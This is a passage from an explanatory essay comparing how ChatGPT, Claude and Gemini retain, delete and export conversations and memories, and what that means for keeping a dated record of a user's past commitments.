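The older evidence may still exist elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary conversations stay in the account unless the user or a workplace policy removes them, so an assistant could in principle go back to the first one. But once a user deletes a conversation, neither they nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it, and OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that some plans and platforms offer a version history for saved memories, the closest thing in these documents to a dated baseline. OpenAI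 recommends a saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always remember, because details drawn from past conversations can change.

Anthropic's Claude files what it remembers under separate topics, which users can read, edit and delete. According to *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, an entry survives even if the user deletes the conversation it came from, but a full reset permanently erases everything. In organizations that set a retention period for conversations, the system can delete entries that nobody has updated for that long. A standing commitment that never comes up in conversation could be lost this way.

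By default, Claude's memory also leaves out the subjects most relevant to the third threshold. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* lists religious beliefs and politics among the sensitive topics that Claude saves only if the user turns on a setting. The setting isn't retroactive, so a woman who turned it on after converting to Islam at 40 would have a record of her new faith but not her old one, although Claude might still find the old one by searching her past conversations. There are good privacy reasons for this default, since a list of people's former religions and political views could do great harm if someone misused it.

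By default, Google deletes activity in its Gemini app after 18 months, though users can choose three months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. With the default setting, an assistant that relied on this history could compare its principal with who they were a year earlier, but by the third year it would have no record from the day it was set up.

For now, anyone who wants a later assistant to have a record of what they once cared about has to keep it themselves. Claude's data exports include its memory, and it has an experimental tool for moving memories between AI services. A dated export from the first year, and a short note on which commitments the standing instructions depend on, would give a future assistant a better baseline than any of these products keeps by default.
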